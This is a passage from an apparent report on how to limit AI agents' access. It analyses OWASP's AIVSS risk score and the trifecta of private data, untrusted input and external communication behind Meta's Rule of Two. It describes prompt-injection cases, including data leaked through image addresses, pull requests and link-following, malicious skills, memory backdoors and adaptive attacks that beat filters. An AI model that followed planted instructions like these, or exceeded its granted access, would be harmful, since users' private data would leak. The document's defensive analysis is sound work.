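The score is for the whole occupation, though, and a tool may do only a small part of the job. Stein found medical tools that process images but none that authorise prescriptions, so a tool from a high-stakes occupation may do something fairly harmless. Scores that understate a tool's risk are more worrying for anyone setting limits. For example, a tool that can erase a company's main database would get the medium score of systems administration.

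### Scope, operation and duration

Like a tool, a permission can be broad or narrow, and its breadth depends on its scope, operation and duration. Scope is the set of resources the permission covers, such as one repository or all the repositories its owner can reach. Operation is what the holder may do to those resources, usually read, write or administer them. Administering means changing settings or deciding who else has access. Duration is how long the permission lasts.

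Platforms already rank operations by how much power they give to change things. As Parkinson and colleagues note, GitHub's roles run from Read through Triage, Write and Maintain to Admin, while AWS sorts every action into List, Read, Tagging, Write or Permissions management. These rankings capture only part of the possible harm. Opening a file of patients' medical records counts only as a read, but if the agent then sends the file to a stranger, nobody can undo the disclosure.

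A permission that is narrow in one respect may be broad in another. GitHub gives each workflow, a script that runs automatically to build or test code, a temporary token only for its repository. GitHub (2021) introduced settings that let developers choose read, write or no access separately for issues, packages, deployments and other resources. But the default was still read and write access to all of them.

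Duration matters because an attacker can use a permission only while it is valid. Write access to 50 repositories for 30 days amounts to 36,000 repository-hours of exposure, while access to one repository for an hour amounts to one. Short, narrow permissions are technically possible. Parkinson and colleagues point to GitHub's installation tokens, which expire after an hour and can cover only named repositories and operations. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that a system should go further and decide on each tool call separately, considering the operation, target, scope and time, as well as whose authority the agent is using and for what task.

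### How much access goes unused

Parkinson and colleagues cite two figures, neither about AI agents, to show that people and programs usually have more access than they need. Cloud identities used just 1% of their permissions, and 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows had more access than they should.

The 1% figure comes from Microsoft's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report*, which draws on more than 500 risk assessments. An identity is an account that belongs to a person or to software, such as an app, a script or a virtual machine. Software identities outnumbered human ones ten to one. More than half of all identities had every permission on every resource. The main cloud platforms offer over 40,000 permissions, so an account that held them all and used 400 would be using only 1%. Over 60% of identities had used none of their permissions in the previous 90 days, which also lowers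 the average share used.

So the 1% partly reflects abandoned accounts and enormous grants, but the access could still do harm. Microsoft considered more than half of the available permissions high-risk, meaning that they could lead to a data leak or disrupt a service, though it also sold a product for finding and removing unused permissions. A year later, Microsoft's *2024 State of Multicloud Security Report* (2024) put the share of permissions in use at 2%.

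The GitHub figure comes from *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows* (Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues, 2022), which examined 447,238 workflows in 213,854 repositories. Only about 900 workflows set their own permissions. The researchers counted the other 99.8% as over-privileged because GitHub's default let them write to the repository, and they argue that software for building and testing code should not normally be able to change it. They didn't check whether each workflow needed write access. Some probably did, because the researchers found the repositories through the activity of GitHub's automation account, a method that favours workflows that change something. The permission setting was only a few months old when they collected the repositories.

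The 99.8% therefore mainly measures how rarely people change a default. In February 2023, GitHub made read-only access the default, but only for new organisations and repositories (GitHub, 2023). That June, it reported that a significant number of workflows still had full write access they didn't need because of their default settings.

Oso's more recent *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026) covers 2.4 million human workers. They used 4% of their permissions over 90 days, and 31% of the workers could modify or delete sensitive data. Oso sells software for controlling agents' permissions, so it has a reason to stress the problem. Still, an agent that works through an employee's login may receive all of that employee's access, including permissions the employee doesn't use.

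Agents themselves have received less study. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined agent skills, which are packages of instructions and code for carrying out a procedure. It found that 6,590 of 68,312 public skills (9.6%) led agents to take sensitive actions beyond what the user's task allowed or required. One skill was supposed to track periods of focused work on the user's own computer. When a user asked for a graph of the past week, the skill also instructed the agent to send the report to an outside Telegram account and collect the computer's command history.

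This 9.6% counts skills with excessive actions, not unused permissions, so it isn't comparable with Microsoft's 1%. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey, only 8% of respondents said their organisation's AI agents never exceeded their intended permissions. Just 16% were highly confident they could detect threats specific to agents, so many of the answers may be guesses. None of these studies measures how much of a typical agent's access goes unused.

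### Why access stays broad

The same action can be necessary for one task and excessive for another. Wu and colleagues describe a skill that analyses a repository and sends a report to an outside address, which is appropriate if the user asked to synchronise the report but excessive if they wanted a summary on their own machine. Agents also don't reliably judge which permissions they need. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) cites a test, AuthBench, in which coding agents often left out permissions that a task required and included others that it didn't.

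Someone who grants an agent too little access finds out at once, because the agent stops halfway through the job. If they grant too much, the job finishes and nothing seems wrong. Parkinson and colleagues expect that users who face repeated requests for access will approve broad increases so that they can get on with their work.

Excess access tends to accumulate. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, describes servers that request more permissions as developers add features and keep those permissions after developers retire the features. Often nobody is responsible for removing them. In the Cloud Security Alliance survey, only 15% of respondents said that more than three quarters of their agents had a defined owner.

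An employee may go years without noticing a permission they don't need. An attacker who takes over an agent can also use the permissions the agent doesn't need, so an operator who grades an agent's permissions by what it normally uses will underestimate the damage it could do.

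## Can one score combine autonomy, tools and permissions?

An operator who wants to limit autonomy, tools and permissions with one score needs a rule for calculating it. OWASP has published a detailed score for agents, the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), which builds on an older score for flaws in ordinary software.

### How security teams score software flaws

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), maintained by FIRST, an international association of security response teams, rates the severity of a security flaw from 0 to 10. An assessor answers set questions about how easily an attacker could exploit the flaw and how much damage would follow. According to IBM's *What is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS)?*, the questions include whether the attacker can work remotely, what privileges they need, and whether the flaw exposes, alters or blocks access to data,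 both in the flawed system and in others connected to it. A score of 9.0 or more is Critical, 7.0 to 8.9 is High, 4.0 to 6.9 is Medium, and anything lower is Low.

This base score describes the worst case and ignores where the software runs, according to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide*. Users can then adjust it for current attacks and their own systems. FIRST's specification, *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, excludes financial losses and threats to life or property from the score's scope.

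A CVSS score therefore doesn't measure the probability of harm or its cost, although people often use it as if it did. A 2018 paper from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, cited in Infosecurity Europe's *Beyond CVSS*, found that companies use CVSS to assess risk and decide what to patch first, though its designers intended neither use. Jerry Gamblin of Cisco told CyberScoop that most complaints about CVSS come from treating it as a complete solution instead of one tool among many.

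### Ten factors for an agent

Huang's *Decoding the Future of AI Security* presented the first release of AIVSS, version 0.5, as a complement to CVSS. Version 0.8 followed on 19 March 2026 (Huang, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, 2026). AppSec Adventures' *OWASP Introduces AI Vulnerability Scoring System for Emerging Threats* (2025) expected version 1.0 in 2026, but the security company Spektion still gave the version as 0.8 in mid-2026, and no later one seems to have appeared.

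OWASP argues that an agent's abilities act as a "force multiplier" for technical flaws. Its example is an SQL injection flaw with a CVSS score of 8.0, which is dangerous in a passive reporting tool but catastrophic in an agent that can read the database, interpret what it finds and email the data to a competitor without asking anyone.

An assessor scores the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of ten factors. A score of 0.5 means the factor is present but limited.

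| Factor | Scores 0 | Scores 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A human always approves | Acts alone in production or critical systems |
| Tools | None, or read-only | Broad, high-authority tools, such as control of cloud services |
| Language | Takes only structured inputs | Plain-language prompts drive its actions |
| Context | Ignores its surroundings | Broad signals from its environment drive its decisions |
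| Non-determinism | Same input, same result | Results vary widely, with weak safeguards |
| Opacity | Fully traceable | Nobody can trace why it acted |
| Persistence | No memory | Remembers across sessions |
| Identity | One fixed account | Takes on different roles as it runs |
| Multi-agent | Works alone | Works within a complex group of agents |
| Self-modification | Fixed set-up | Can change its tools or write and run code |

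The assessor adds up the ten values and puts the total into two formulas:

uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The first formula raises the flaw's CVSS score by part of the gap between that score and 10. For an agent with a factor sum of 5, it adds half the gap, before applying the threat multiplier. This keeps the score from exceeding 10, but the agent's characteristics add less to the score as the flaw gets worse.

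The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if someone has shown that an attack works, and 0.5 if the attack is only theoretical. OWASP sets the default at 0.97, almost as high as for an active attack, because an attack on an agent is often just text that anyone can copy, and because attackers can use AI to turn a published description into a working attack.

The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or absent protections, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones. The default is 1, since protections for agents are often incomplete or untested. To use 0.67, an assessor has to show that the protections work under real conditions.

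In OWASP's example of tool misuse, an attacker feeds malicious instructions to a publicly available agent, which then uses internal code-generation tools to infect the company's systems. The CVSS score is 9.4. The agent scores 1 on each of eight factors and 0.5 each on persistence and self-modification, for a total of 9. The uplift is 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.97 = 0.52, so the final score with no mitigation is 9.9.

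### Autonomy and tools as substitutes

A flaw that leaves more room for uplift shows most clearly how the formula treats combinations. The figures here are illustrative and do not come from OWASP. Suppose a flaw has a CVSS score of 6.0, the threat multiplier is 0.97, there is no mitigation, and the eight factors other than autonomy and tools add up to 4.

| Agent | Factor sum | Uplift | AIVSS |
|---|---|---|---|
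| No autonomy, no tool power | 4 | 1.55 | 7.6 |
| Full autonomy, no tool power | 5 | 1.94 | 7.9 |
| No autonomy, full tool power | 5 | 1.94 | 7.9 |
| Full autonomy, full tool power | 6 | 2.33 | 8.3 |

Full autonomy adds 0.39 to the unrounded score whether the agent can only read or has complete control of a company's cloud services. Less autonomy can therefore offset more powerful tools at a fixed rate, and an agent with both high autonomy and powerful tools gets no extra penalty for the combination.

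Adding the factors fits badly with the reasoning behind the score. The agent in the SQL injection example is so dangerous because it can read the data and send it out, both without approval. If a harm needs both autonomy and a powerful tool, its risk should behave more like a product than a sum, staying near zero while either is near zero and rising sharply when both are high. The uplift multiplies the factor sum by the gap in the CVSS score, but the factors themselves are only added together.

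Adding is more reasonable for harms that need only a powerful tool or only high autonomy. For example, a powerful tool can do damage even when a human approves every step, because people approve most of what an agent asks for. But the formula combines the two factors in the same way for every kind of harm.

The formula counts each factor as a tenth of the total, whatever the harm. It doesn't use OWASP's table of the factors that matter most for each risk, which lists autonomy, tools and language for tool misuse. An operator could therefore stop requiring human approval, which raises autonomy from 0 to 1, and keep the same score by introducing complete logs, which lower opacity from 1 to 0. But logs only help people find out afterwards what the agent did.

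For the most severe flaws, the factors barely change the result. At a CVSS score of 9.4, one factor can change it by at most 0.06. If the agent in the tool-misuse example lost all its autonomy and tool power but its CVSS score stayed the same, the result would drop from 9.9 to 9.8.

In practice, its CVSS score would probably change. OWASP based the 9.4 partly on the agent's ability to run code and its connections to internal systems, so an assessor would have to rate the flaw again if those were removed. Tighter limits can therefore lower the overall score, but mostly through the CVSS part. Basing the CVSS score on this access also counts it twice, once as the damage an attacker could do and once as a factor that amplifies that damage.

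### Where permissions go

AIVSS has no separate factor for permissions. Its tools factor covers the "breadth and privilege level" of an agent's tools, so one grade combines tool breadth and permissions. An agent with a single tool that can pay any amount from a company's account has few tools but high privilege, while an agent with 40 tools and a token for one test repository has many tools but low privilege. The rubric gives 0.5 for tools that both read and write but are "heavily scoped", and 1 for tools that are broad and have high authority, so an assessor could defend either grade for the payment agent.

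Read-only access scores 0 no matter how much the agent can read. The GitHub assistant with two reading tools would get the same grade whether its token covered one public repository or every private repository its user can reach. The second token would be much more useful to an attacker who wanted the private code.

The identity factor doesn't fill this gap because it measures whether an agent's role changes, not how powerful the role is. An agent that always runs as an administrator has a fixed identity and scores 0. The CVSS part does reflect an account's power, through the damage an attacker could do by exploiting the flaw. But anyone who wants to limit permissions separately would have to extract their effect from three different parts of the calculation.

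### What strong mitigation does to the score

The mitigation factor multiplies the whole score, including the CVSS part. Strong mitigation lowers the tool-misuse example from 9.9 (Critical) to 6.6 (Medium). No agent with strong mitigation can score above 6.7, even if it scores the maximum on all ten factors and has a flaw that attackers are already exploiting. OWASP calls the CVSS score the "baseline risk floor", but the example's final score of 6.6 is well below its CVSS score of 9.4.

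OWASP says it goes no lower than 0.67 because no protection can remove all the risk from systems that behave unpredictably. It says the designers chose the value by agreement and may revise it as organisations report how well their protections work. It doesn't explain why strong protection should take a third off the score for every kind of flaw.

A lower score is appropriate if the protections work, but the score depends heavily on one judgement about mitigation, with three possible answers. In the tool-misuse example, moving from no mitigation to strong mitigation lowers the score by 3.3 points, more than fifty times as much as removing a whole factor. An optimistic assessor could also count the same control twice, for example by lowering the autonomy grade because human approval is required and then listing that approval as a mitigation.

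### Why the scores can't form a budget

OWASP warns that AIVSS scores are ordinal, meaning they rank flaws but don't measure the distance between them. Going from 5 to 6 doesn't represent the same increase in real damage as going from 9 to 10. OWASP therefore tells users not to average scores, and to treat scores in the same severity band as equivalent when deciding what to fix first. All four agents in the comparison above are in the High band, so this advice gives the agent with full autonomy and full tool power the same priority as the one with neither.

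The scores shouldn't be added into a risk budget, for the same reason they shouldn't be averaged. Suppose one agent has two flaws that score 4.0 each, and another has a single flaw that scores 7.0. The first agent has the higher total, at 8 against 7. But if a flaw scoring 4.0 causes average losses of $1,000 a year and one scoring 7.0 causes $100,000, the first agent's flaws cause losses of $2,000 a year and the second's $100,000. Ordinal scores only rank the flaws, and many different losses would fit the same ranking, so the totals can't be used to tell which agent is riskier.

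A risk budget needs a unit that represents the same amount of risk everywhere on its scale, such as expected losses in dollars or the probability of serious harm. But a two-point difference in AIVSS might represent much more risk near the top of the scale than near the bottom. Adding up the scores of an agent's flaws would also count its autonomy once for each flaw.

The formula has the same problem, because CVSS scores and the grades for the ten factors are also ordinal. It adds 0.5 for going from "a human always approves" to "acts alone in a sandbox" and another 0.5 for going from there to acting alone in production, but nobody has established that the two steps add equal risk.

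*AIVSS Maturity and Prioritization*, a tool for ranking flaws in AI systems, treats CVSS scores as ranked labels, so it sorts flaws instead of doing arithmetic on their scores. Flaws linked to a risk factor that an assessor has confirmed come first, followed by those where the assessment was inconclusive, then those that nobody has assessed. Within each group, the most severe flaws come first. Sorting is more defensible mathematically, but it puts a minor flaw with a confirmed factor ahead of a critical flaw that nobody has assessed yet.

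### What the score is good for

Much of this criticism would be unfair if AIVSS were only a way to decide which flaws to fix first. Its scores would then only need to put flaws in order, and a security team with 300 flaws and time to fix 20 has to rank them somehow. OWASP says the scores should be one of many inputs and that they don't guarantee any system's security.

A team can also use AIVSS to decide what kind of repair to make. In another of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually changes the goal of a long-running assistant until it gives inaccurate answers. The CVSS score is only 2.1, but the agent's characteristics raise the final score to 7.1. When this increase is much larger than the CVSS score, as here, the team should restrict the agent rather than focus on the technical flaw. It can reduce the agent's autonomy, limit its tools, shorten its memory or increase human oversight.

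The formula responds well to such changes when the CVSS score is low. Removing this assistant's long-term memory and its ability to modify itself would lower its score from 7.1 (High) to 5.5 (Medium). But the example is strange for anyone worried about powerful agents, because this assistant scores 0 for tools and still ranks above the code-generating agent with strong mitigation, which scores 6.6.

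OWASP suggests using the scores both to rank repairs and to classify each agent as high, moderate or low risk before release. A committee would choose the class using the scores and its own judgement, and the class would determine how much testing the agent needs and who has to approve it. The formula's lack of a penalty for dangerous combinations matters here because the score then affects how much autonomy and access an agent may have.

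### Decision tables instead of sums

OWASP is working with partners on a companion method that adapts Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which the Software Engineering Institute developed for ordinary software flaws. Instead of adding up numbers, an assessor answers a few questions, each with a small number of possible answers, and looks up the result in a table. CERT/CC, the institute's centre for coordinating responses to security flaws, says in *What is SSVC?* that every question and outcome should be explainable to a non-expert.

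CERT/CC has drafted a set of these tables for agents. The main one, in its *AIVSS*, has three questions: whether attackers are exploiting the flaw, how powerful the agent is, and how critical the systems it can affect are. The answers determine whether to defer the repair, schedule it, do it ahead of schedule or do it immediately. Even a closely supervised "copilot" requires an immediate repair if attackers are exploiting the flaw and the systems are critical. The draft is unfinished, and its introduction is still a placeholder.

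According to CERT/CC's *AIVSS Agentic Impact Level*, assessors rate an agent's power using further tables, which they fill in for the whole system rather than for each flaw. This is more useful to an operator who wants to limit an agent than a score for each flaw. One of these tables, in CERT/CC's *AIVSS Execution Power*, combines autonomy, tool use, self-modification and planning, each with three levels. A combination counts as "high leverage" if at least two of the four are at the top level, which is true of 33 of the 81 possible combinations.

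A single score can capture the danger of combining autonomy with broad permissions. Suppose an agent can't modify itself and only reacts to immediate inputs. It is rated "capable", the middle category, if it acts freely with read-only access, or if it has administrator access but needs approval for every action. If it has administrator access and acts freely, it is rated "high leverage".

The distinction disappears for an agent that can plan and carry out several steps independently, as most useful agents can. Such an agent is at the top level for planning, so it needs only one more top level to count as "high leverage". The reader that runs freely and the administrator that needs approval both get this rating, as does an agent that combines their powers. The table counts independent action under both autonomy and planning, so it loses most of its ability to tell such agents apart.

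The GitHub proposal *Changes to Agentic Impact Level component decision tables*, by CERT/CC contributor ahouseholder, lists separate questions for the power of an agent's tools, its right to run code and its direct access to critical systems. It also moves self-modification to another table. The separate questions would bring the method closer to grading tool breadth and permissions independently.

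### Do assessors agree, and do scores predict harm?

A score is of little use if competent assessors give the same agent very different results. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a protocol that lets agents make payments, tested how consistently people rate threats with AIVSS. One assessor scored a set of threats, then eight people from universities and industry practised on two examples and rated threats independently. They answered the CVSS questions and graded the ten factors, and the researchers calculated the severity bands from their answers. Pairs of raters agreed on the band 92.3% of the time, and 111 of 120 ratings matched the first assessor's band.

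That is a good result, and the study was more careful than most. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) surveyed 55 papers on evaluating agents and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement between raters. *Beyond the Mandate* used such measures, although its 92.3% figure is not corrected for chance.

However, agreement on bands can be high because of chance or the way the score is calculated. In OWASP's ten worked examples, seven flaws are Critical and three are High. Two people who assigned bands at random in those proportions would agree 58% of the time. And when a flaw's CVSS score is 9.0 or more and there is no mitigation, the result is Critical whatever raters enter for the ten factors, so they could disagree completely about an agent's autonomy and tools and still produce the same band.

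Agreement also doesn't show that the scores are right. No published study appears to have tested whether agents with higher AIVSS scores go on to cause more harm. The decision tables need the same kind of evidence, and the Software Engineering Institute's report on the second version of SSVC listed further testing of them as future work.

*AgentStripes* (2026), which proposes a different score for agents, describes how such a test might work. It combines a maturity score with a separate safety gate, which can hold an agent back however well it scores. It predicts that agents held back by the gate will commit more violations under authorised attack than agents with the same score that pass it, and sets 10 percentage points as the smallest difference that would matter. It also predicts that more than half of the agents held back will have a weakness that their score alone doesn't reveal. If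 a later study confirms these predictions, it will be evidence that a total score can hide a dangerous weakness, and that an operator needs some limits that a good score elsewhere can't offset.

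## Does forbidding dangerous combinations work better than adding up risks?

A ceiling forbids combinations of properties that may each be useful and fairly harmless alone but together let an outsider make the agent act against its user.

### The lethal trifecta

Simon Willison (2025), the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", warned in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* against giving one agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. He argues that an attacker can easily trick an agent with all three into finding the private data and sending it out. Untrusted content is any text or image that an attacker could control, including an email from a stranger.

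External communication covers more than sending messages. If an agent can load an image from the web, it can write stolen text into the image's address, and the attacker's server receives the text with the request. In the attack on the GitHub assistant, one tool server supplied all three parts of the trifecta, and the private code leaked through pull requests (proposed code changes).

Willison advises people who combine tools to avoid the trifecta entirely instead of relying on filters. Vendors advertise filters that catch 95% of attacks, which Willison considers a failing grade in web security. If each new wording of an attack has an independent 5% chance of getting past the filter, an attacker who tries 50 wordings has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95⁵⁰).

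### The Rule of Two

The trifecta is about stolen data, but a hijacked agent can also delete files or make payments. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers these harms too. Within one session, an unsupervised agent may have at most two of these properties:

- **Untrusted input:** it can process material that an attacker may have written.
- **Sensitive access:** it can reach sensitive systems or private data.
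- **Power to act:** it can communicate externally or change state, for example by editing a file or placing an order.

A new session starts with a fresh context window, the text the model works from. If a task needs all three properties in one session, Meta requires the agent to give up autonomy and work under supervision, through human approval or "another reliable means of validation". Meta intends the rule to apply until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection.

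### Three versions of Email-Bot

Meta's main example is Email-Bot, an imaginary assistant that summarises new mail, searches old mail and sends replies. As with OWASP's mail assistant, an attacker uses a spam email to make the bot forward private messages. The attack works only if the bot reads the spam, gathers the private mail and sends it out. Each permitted pair of properties blocks one of these steps.

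Without untrusted input, the bot handles only mail from trustworthy senders, such as close friends, so the spam never reaches the model. The user gets no help with mail from anyone else, such as a new customer. An attack can also still get through if a friend forwards an attacker's text or loses control of an account.

Without sensitive access, the bot can read the spam and send mail, but it has no real inbox to search. Meta suggests running it in a test environment, which makes it nearly useless to a user who wanted help with their own mail. The same two abilities suit a web research assistant much better. Meta's version browses in a sandbox with none of the user's logins.

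Without unrestricted power to act, the bot can still read, search and summarize everything, but a human must check any new mail before it goes to someone who isn't a trusted recipient. Most people would probably choose this version. Meta's travel assistant works similarly. It can search the web and use private details, but it must ask before making a reservation or paying a deposit.

This version has weaknesses too. People who approve drafts all day may stop reading them, and attackers can steal data even through messages to a trusted recipient. Willison, in *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, describes a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which could email its user without approval. Those emails could include images from outside websites, so opening one could send an attacker download links for the user's files.

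### A coding agent that reads only trusted text

Meta also describes an internal coding agent that writes and runs code across a company's infrastructure. It needs access to some production systems and the power to change them, and its developers want few human interruptions, so it must not take in untrusted input. Meta suggests filtering everything the agent reads by author, with people reviewing material the filter wrongly excluded.

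This is difficult because so much of what a coding agent reads could come from an attacker. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), a design for resisting prompt injection, classes repository files, command output and project settings as untrusted, but a coding agent can do very little without them. A company could decide to trust its own employees' files, but its software may also depend on packages written by strangers. Willison imagines a package whose instructions tell the agent to fetch model files before running the tests. This would look like ordinary setup work, but the program used for the download would steal data.

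### Changing properties during a task

An agent can sometimes use all three properties in one session, as long as it never has them all at once. In Meta's example of a one-way switch, an agent starts with untrusted input and the power to act, so it can research freely on the internet. It loses the ability to communicate before it gains access to internal systems, so it can compare what it found online with the company's private data but can't send the result to an outsider.

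The agent can't safely switch back, because the web pages it read are still in its context. If it could communicate again, an instruction planted in one of those pages could make it send out the private data. Untrusted input and sensitive access are also hard to give up partway through a session, because any planted instructions or database records the agent has already read stay in its context after it loses access to the web or the database.

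The ability to act is easier to remove, but the operator has to remove all of it. Meta mentions only disabling communication in this example, but an agent that could still edit internal systems could follow a planted instruction to delete records.

*AgentStripes* proposes a similar condition for its maturity score. To earn 2 out of 3 for separating untrusted input, an agent that has read such input must either get approval before taking consequential actions or be limited to a list of actions fixed beforehand. Marking text as untrusted earns at most 1, because a model can still follow instructions in the marked text.

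Developers can also divide a task between sessions. *L3M* (2026) describes an agent that sorts bug reports without reading them. A separate program gives each public report to a new subagent that has no project files or network access. The subagent classifies whether the report describes a regression (a fault in something that used to work), and the program passes only "yes", "no" or "unclear" to the main agent. An attacker who takes over the subagent can change only which word the main agent receives. That could still cause a real bug to go unfixed, but it can't make the main agent publish private code.

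One word is enough for sorting bugs, but many tasks need more information. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* (2026) warns that agents sometimes do worse when developers reduce untrusted text to a few approved types of data, because the agents lose context. In *Twin Agent* (2026), one agent reads the untrusted material and sends limited hints to another, which takes the privileged actions.

### Why removing one property beats halving three

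The data theft succeeds only if all three steps work. Suppose each step would certainly succeed without limits, and an operator can lower each step's chance of success independently. Adding up the three chances would then lead the operator to different decisions than using the actual probability of theft.

| Limits | Sum of the three chances | Probability of theft |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1 × 1 × 1 = 100% |
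| Halve all three | 1.5 | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5% |
| Remove one | 2 | 1 × 1 × 0 = 0% |

Halving all three gives the lowest sum, but only removing one prevents the theft. The 12.5% is the risk from a single attempt. After ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.875¹⁰, or about 74%. Halving an agent's access may not halve the chance of theft, since an agent that can read half a mailbox can still leak that half every time.

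Adding up risks works better for harms that don't depend on each other. If an agent could cause three unrelated accidents that were equally likely and equally harmful, halving the chance of each would prevent more damage on average than eliminating one. The Rule of Two also doesn't measure how much access an agent has or how long the agent keeps it. An operator may therefore want both kinds of limit, and Parkinson and colleagues combine them by using the rule as an upper limit within a running risk budget.

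The zero in the table assumes that the operator has removed the property completely, which is hard to do. For example, Anthropic restricted which web addresses its Claude chatbot could open, so that an attacker couldn't make it put private data into an address. But Claude could also follow links on pages it had already opened. Willison describes how Ayush Paul built a site that got Claude to spell out details about its user by following links one letter at a time. Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since blocked this method.

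With a gap like this, the probability is no longer zero. But engineers can fix a faulty rule about links once they find it, whereas they don't yet know how to make a model ignore every planted instruction.

### Harm without private data

Two days after Meta published the rule, Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, praised it for covering more than data theft. But he objected that Meta's diagram labelled the combination of untrusted input and the power to change state as "safe", when this pair can cause harm even without access to private data.

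Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that sensitive access covers any sensitive system, not only private data. An agent without such access can act freely only where nothing important is at stake, such as in a tightly sealed sandbox. Meta also changed the label on the pairs from "safe" to "lower risk".

Ayzenberg answers the objection largely by definition. A system counts as sensitive if changing it could do serious harm, but someone has to recognise this before giving the agent access. Ayzenberg also defines which systems matter by the security consequences for the agent's user. A hijacked research assistant that fills in web forms could flood a stranger's site with spam without harming its user. Meta acknowledges that the rule isn't enough to protect against spam.

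*MCP Colors* (Kellogg, 2025) proposes a stricter rule that uses only two properties, untrusted content and critical actions. Kellogg left out private data because it is always present in his work. In Willison's (2025) explanation of the scheme, a critical action is anything you wouldn't want an attacker to trigger. Developers label each tool red for untrusted content or blue for critical actions, and set up the agent to avoid mixing the two.

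The browser rule that inspired Meta's also supports a stricter limit. Chromium's *The Rule Of 2* limits code in the software behind Google Chrome to at most two of untrustworthy inputs, high privilege and a programming language that permits memory errors. Browser programmers can often rewrite risky code in a safer language, but agent developers have no language model that is immune to prompt injection. If the model counts as the unsafe language, the agent already has one of the two risks it is allowed, so it can have untrustworthy inputs or high privilege but not both.

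### Deciding what counts as sensitive or untrusted

Both rules depend on correct labels. Red Hat points out that attackers can manipulate input that was once trustworthy. A company's own database may also contain text from outsiders. In an attack on Salesforce's agents that Willison describes, the malicious instructions arrived through a web form for potential customers, and an employee triggered them by asking the agent about the new entry. Databricks, a data platform company, advises developers to trace data to its source and to check comments, free-text fields and attachments.

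Each label also covers large differences in degree. Access to one person's calendar and to a whole company's payroll both count as sensitive, so an agent could move from one to the other without breaking the rule. Meta therefore describes the rule as a supplement to least privilege, not a substitute for it.

Stored memory is another difficult case. A security blogger, commenting on Meta's post *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), asks whether "change state" includes changes to an agent's own memory. This matters because the rule applies to one session at a time. An attacker could plant an instruction in memory during a harmless session, and the agent could read it later when it has access to private data. McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos in *Inside the lethal trifecta*, calls such an entry "a backdoor that loads every session" and recommends logging every memory change as a security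 event. An operator applying the Rule of Two would also have to treat memory as untrusted input if an earlier session could have contaminated it.

### Products that need all three

The most common practical complaint about forbidding dangerous combinations is that people want agents to read their data, understand outside information and take action. McKerchar calls the resulting danger "the architectural cost of usefulness" and says pilot projects have failed because the agents were too constrained.

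Databricks has included the three conditions in its AI security framework. It says that removing one works best but that most agents need some of all three, so it recommends nine controls that reduce the risk from each. Its example agent, Social Gauge, combines social media posts with customer records and writes the results to internal tables. The agent has only the permissions of the person using it, and a network policy blocks connections to any destination that an administrator hasn't approved. The network policy comes close to removing external communication, but a planted instruction could still make the agent corrupt the internal tables.

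Another control is a filter that detects malicious prompts. When Databricks tested filters on a few hundred known attacks, the success rate fell by more than 90%, but this is weak evidence about determined attackers. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), which Willison discusses, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues let attackers adapt to 12 published defences. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the defences, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Against PromptGuard, which is from the same family as a filter Databricks used, fixed attacks succeeded 26% of the time and adaptive attacks 94%.

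OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* describes an optional, stricter ChatGPT setting that limits outgoing network requests, which means losing some useful features. Willison thinks external communication is usually the easiest part of the trifecta to remove, and likes that the setting doesn't rely on an AI model's judgement. The setting doesn't stop planted instructions from making an answer wrong. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, said the mode is for people at higher risk, not for everyone.

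Better models could eventually make these sacrifices unnecessary. After none of 720 prompt injections succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, Anthropic's Thariq Shihipar wrote that the company should have called its announcement "defeating the lethal trifecta". Willison wants more independent confirmation. Zero successes in 720 independent attempts would still be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%, and these attempts covered only 72 scenarios. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that OWASP's Ariel Fogel still called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" in June 2026.

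### Harm without an attacker

The Rule of Two targets prompt injection, but an agent can also do harm through its own mistakes. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) notes that even a cooperative agent can go beyond its assignment because its credentials allow it to. Meta's coding agent satisfies the rule while having access to production systems and the power to change them, so it could still delete a database by running the wrong command. An agent with harmful aims of its own could also do damage without an attacker's instruction. Meta says the rule is not enough to protect against agent mistakes or excessive privileges.

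The three permitted pairs therefore offer different amounts of protection. Removing the power to act prevents harmful actions whatever their cause, although the agent can still mislead its user. Removing sensitive access limits the damage from attacks and mistakes. Removing untrusted input protects only against outsiders, so an agent like Meta's coder also needs limits on how much it can change and how long it keeps its access.

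## Can an agent's access be rationed while it works?

Two proposals from 2026 use a running account to limit how much an agent does and how long it keeps its access. One charges the agent for every minute it holds a permission, and the other for every action. Both build on earlier attempts to ration human employees' access.

### Risk tokens for people

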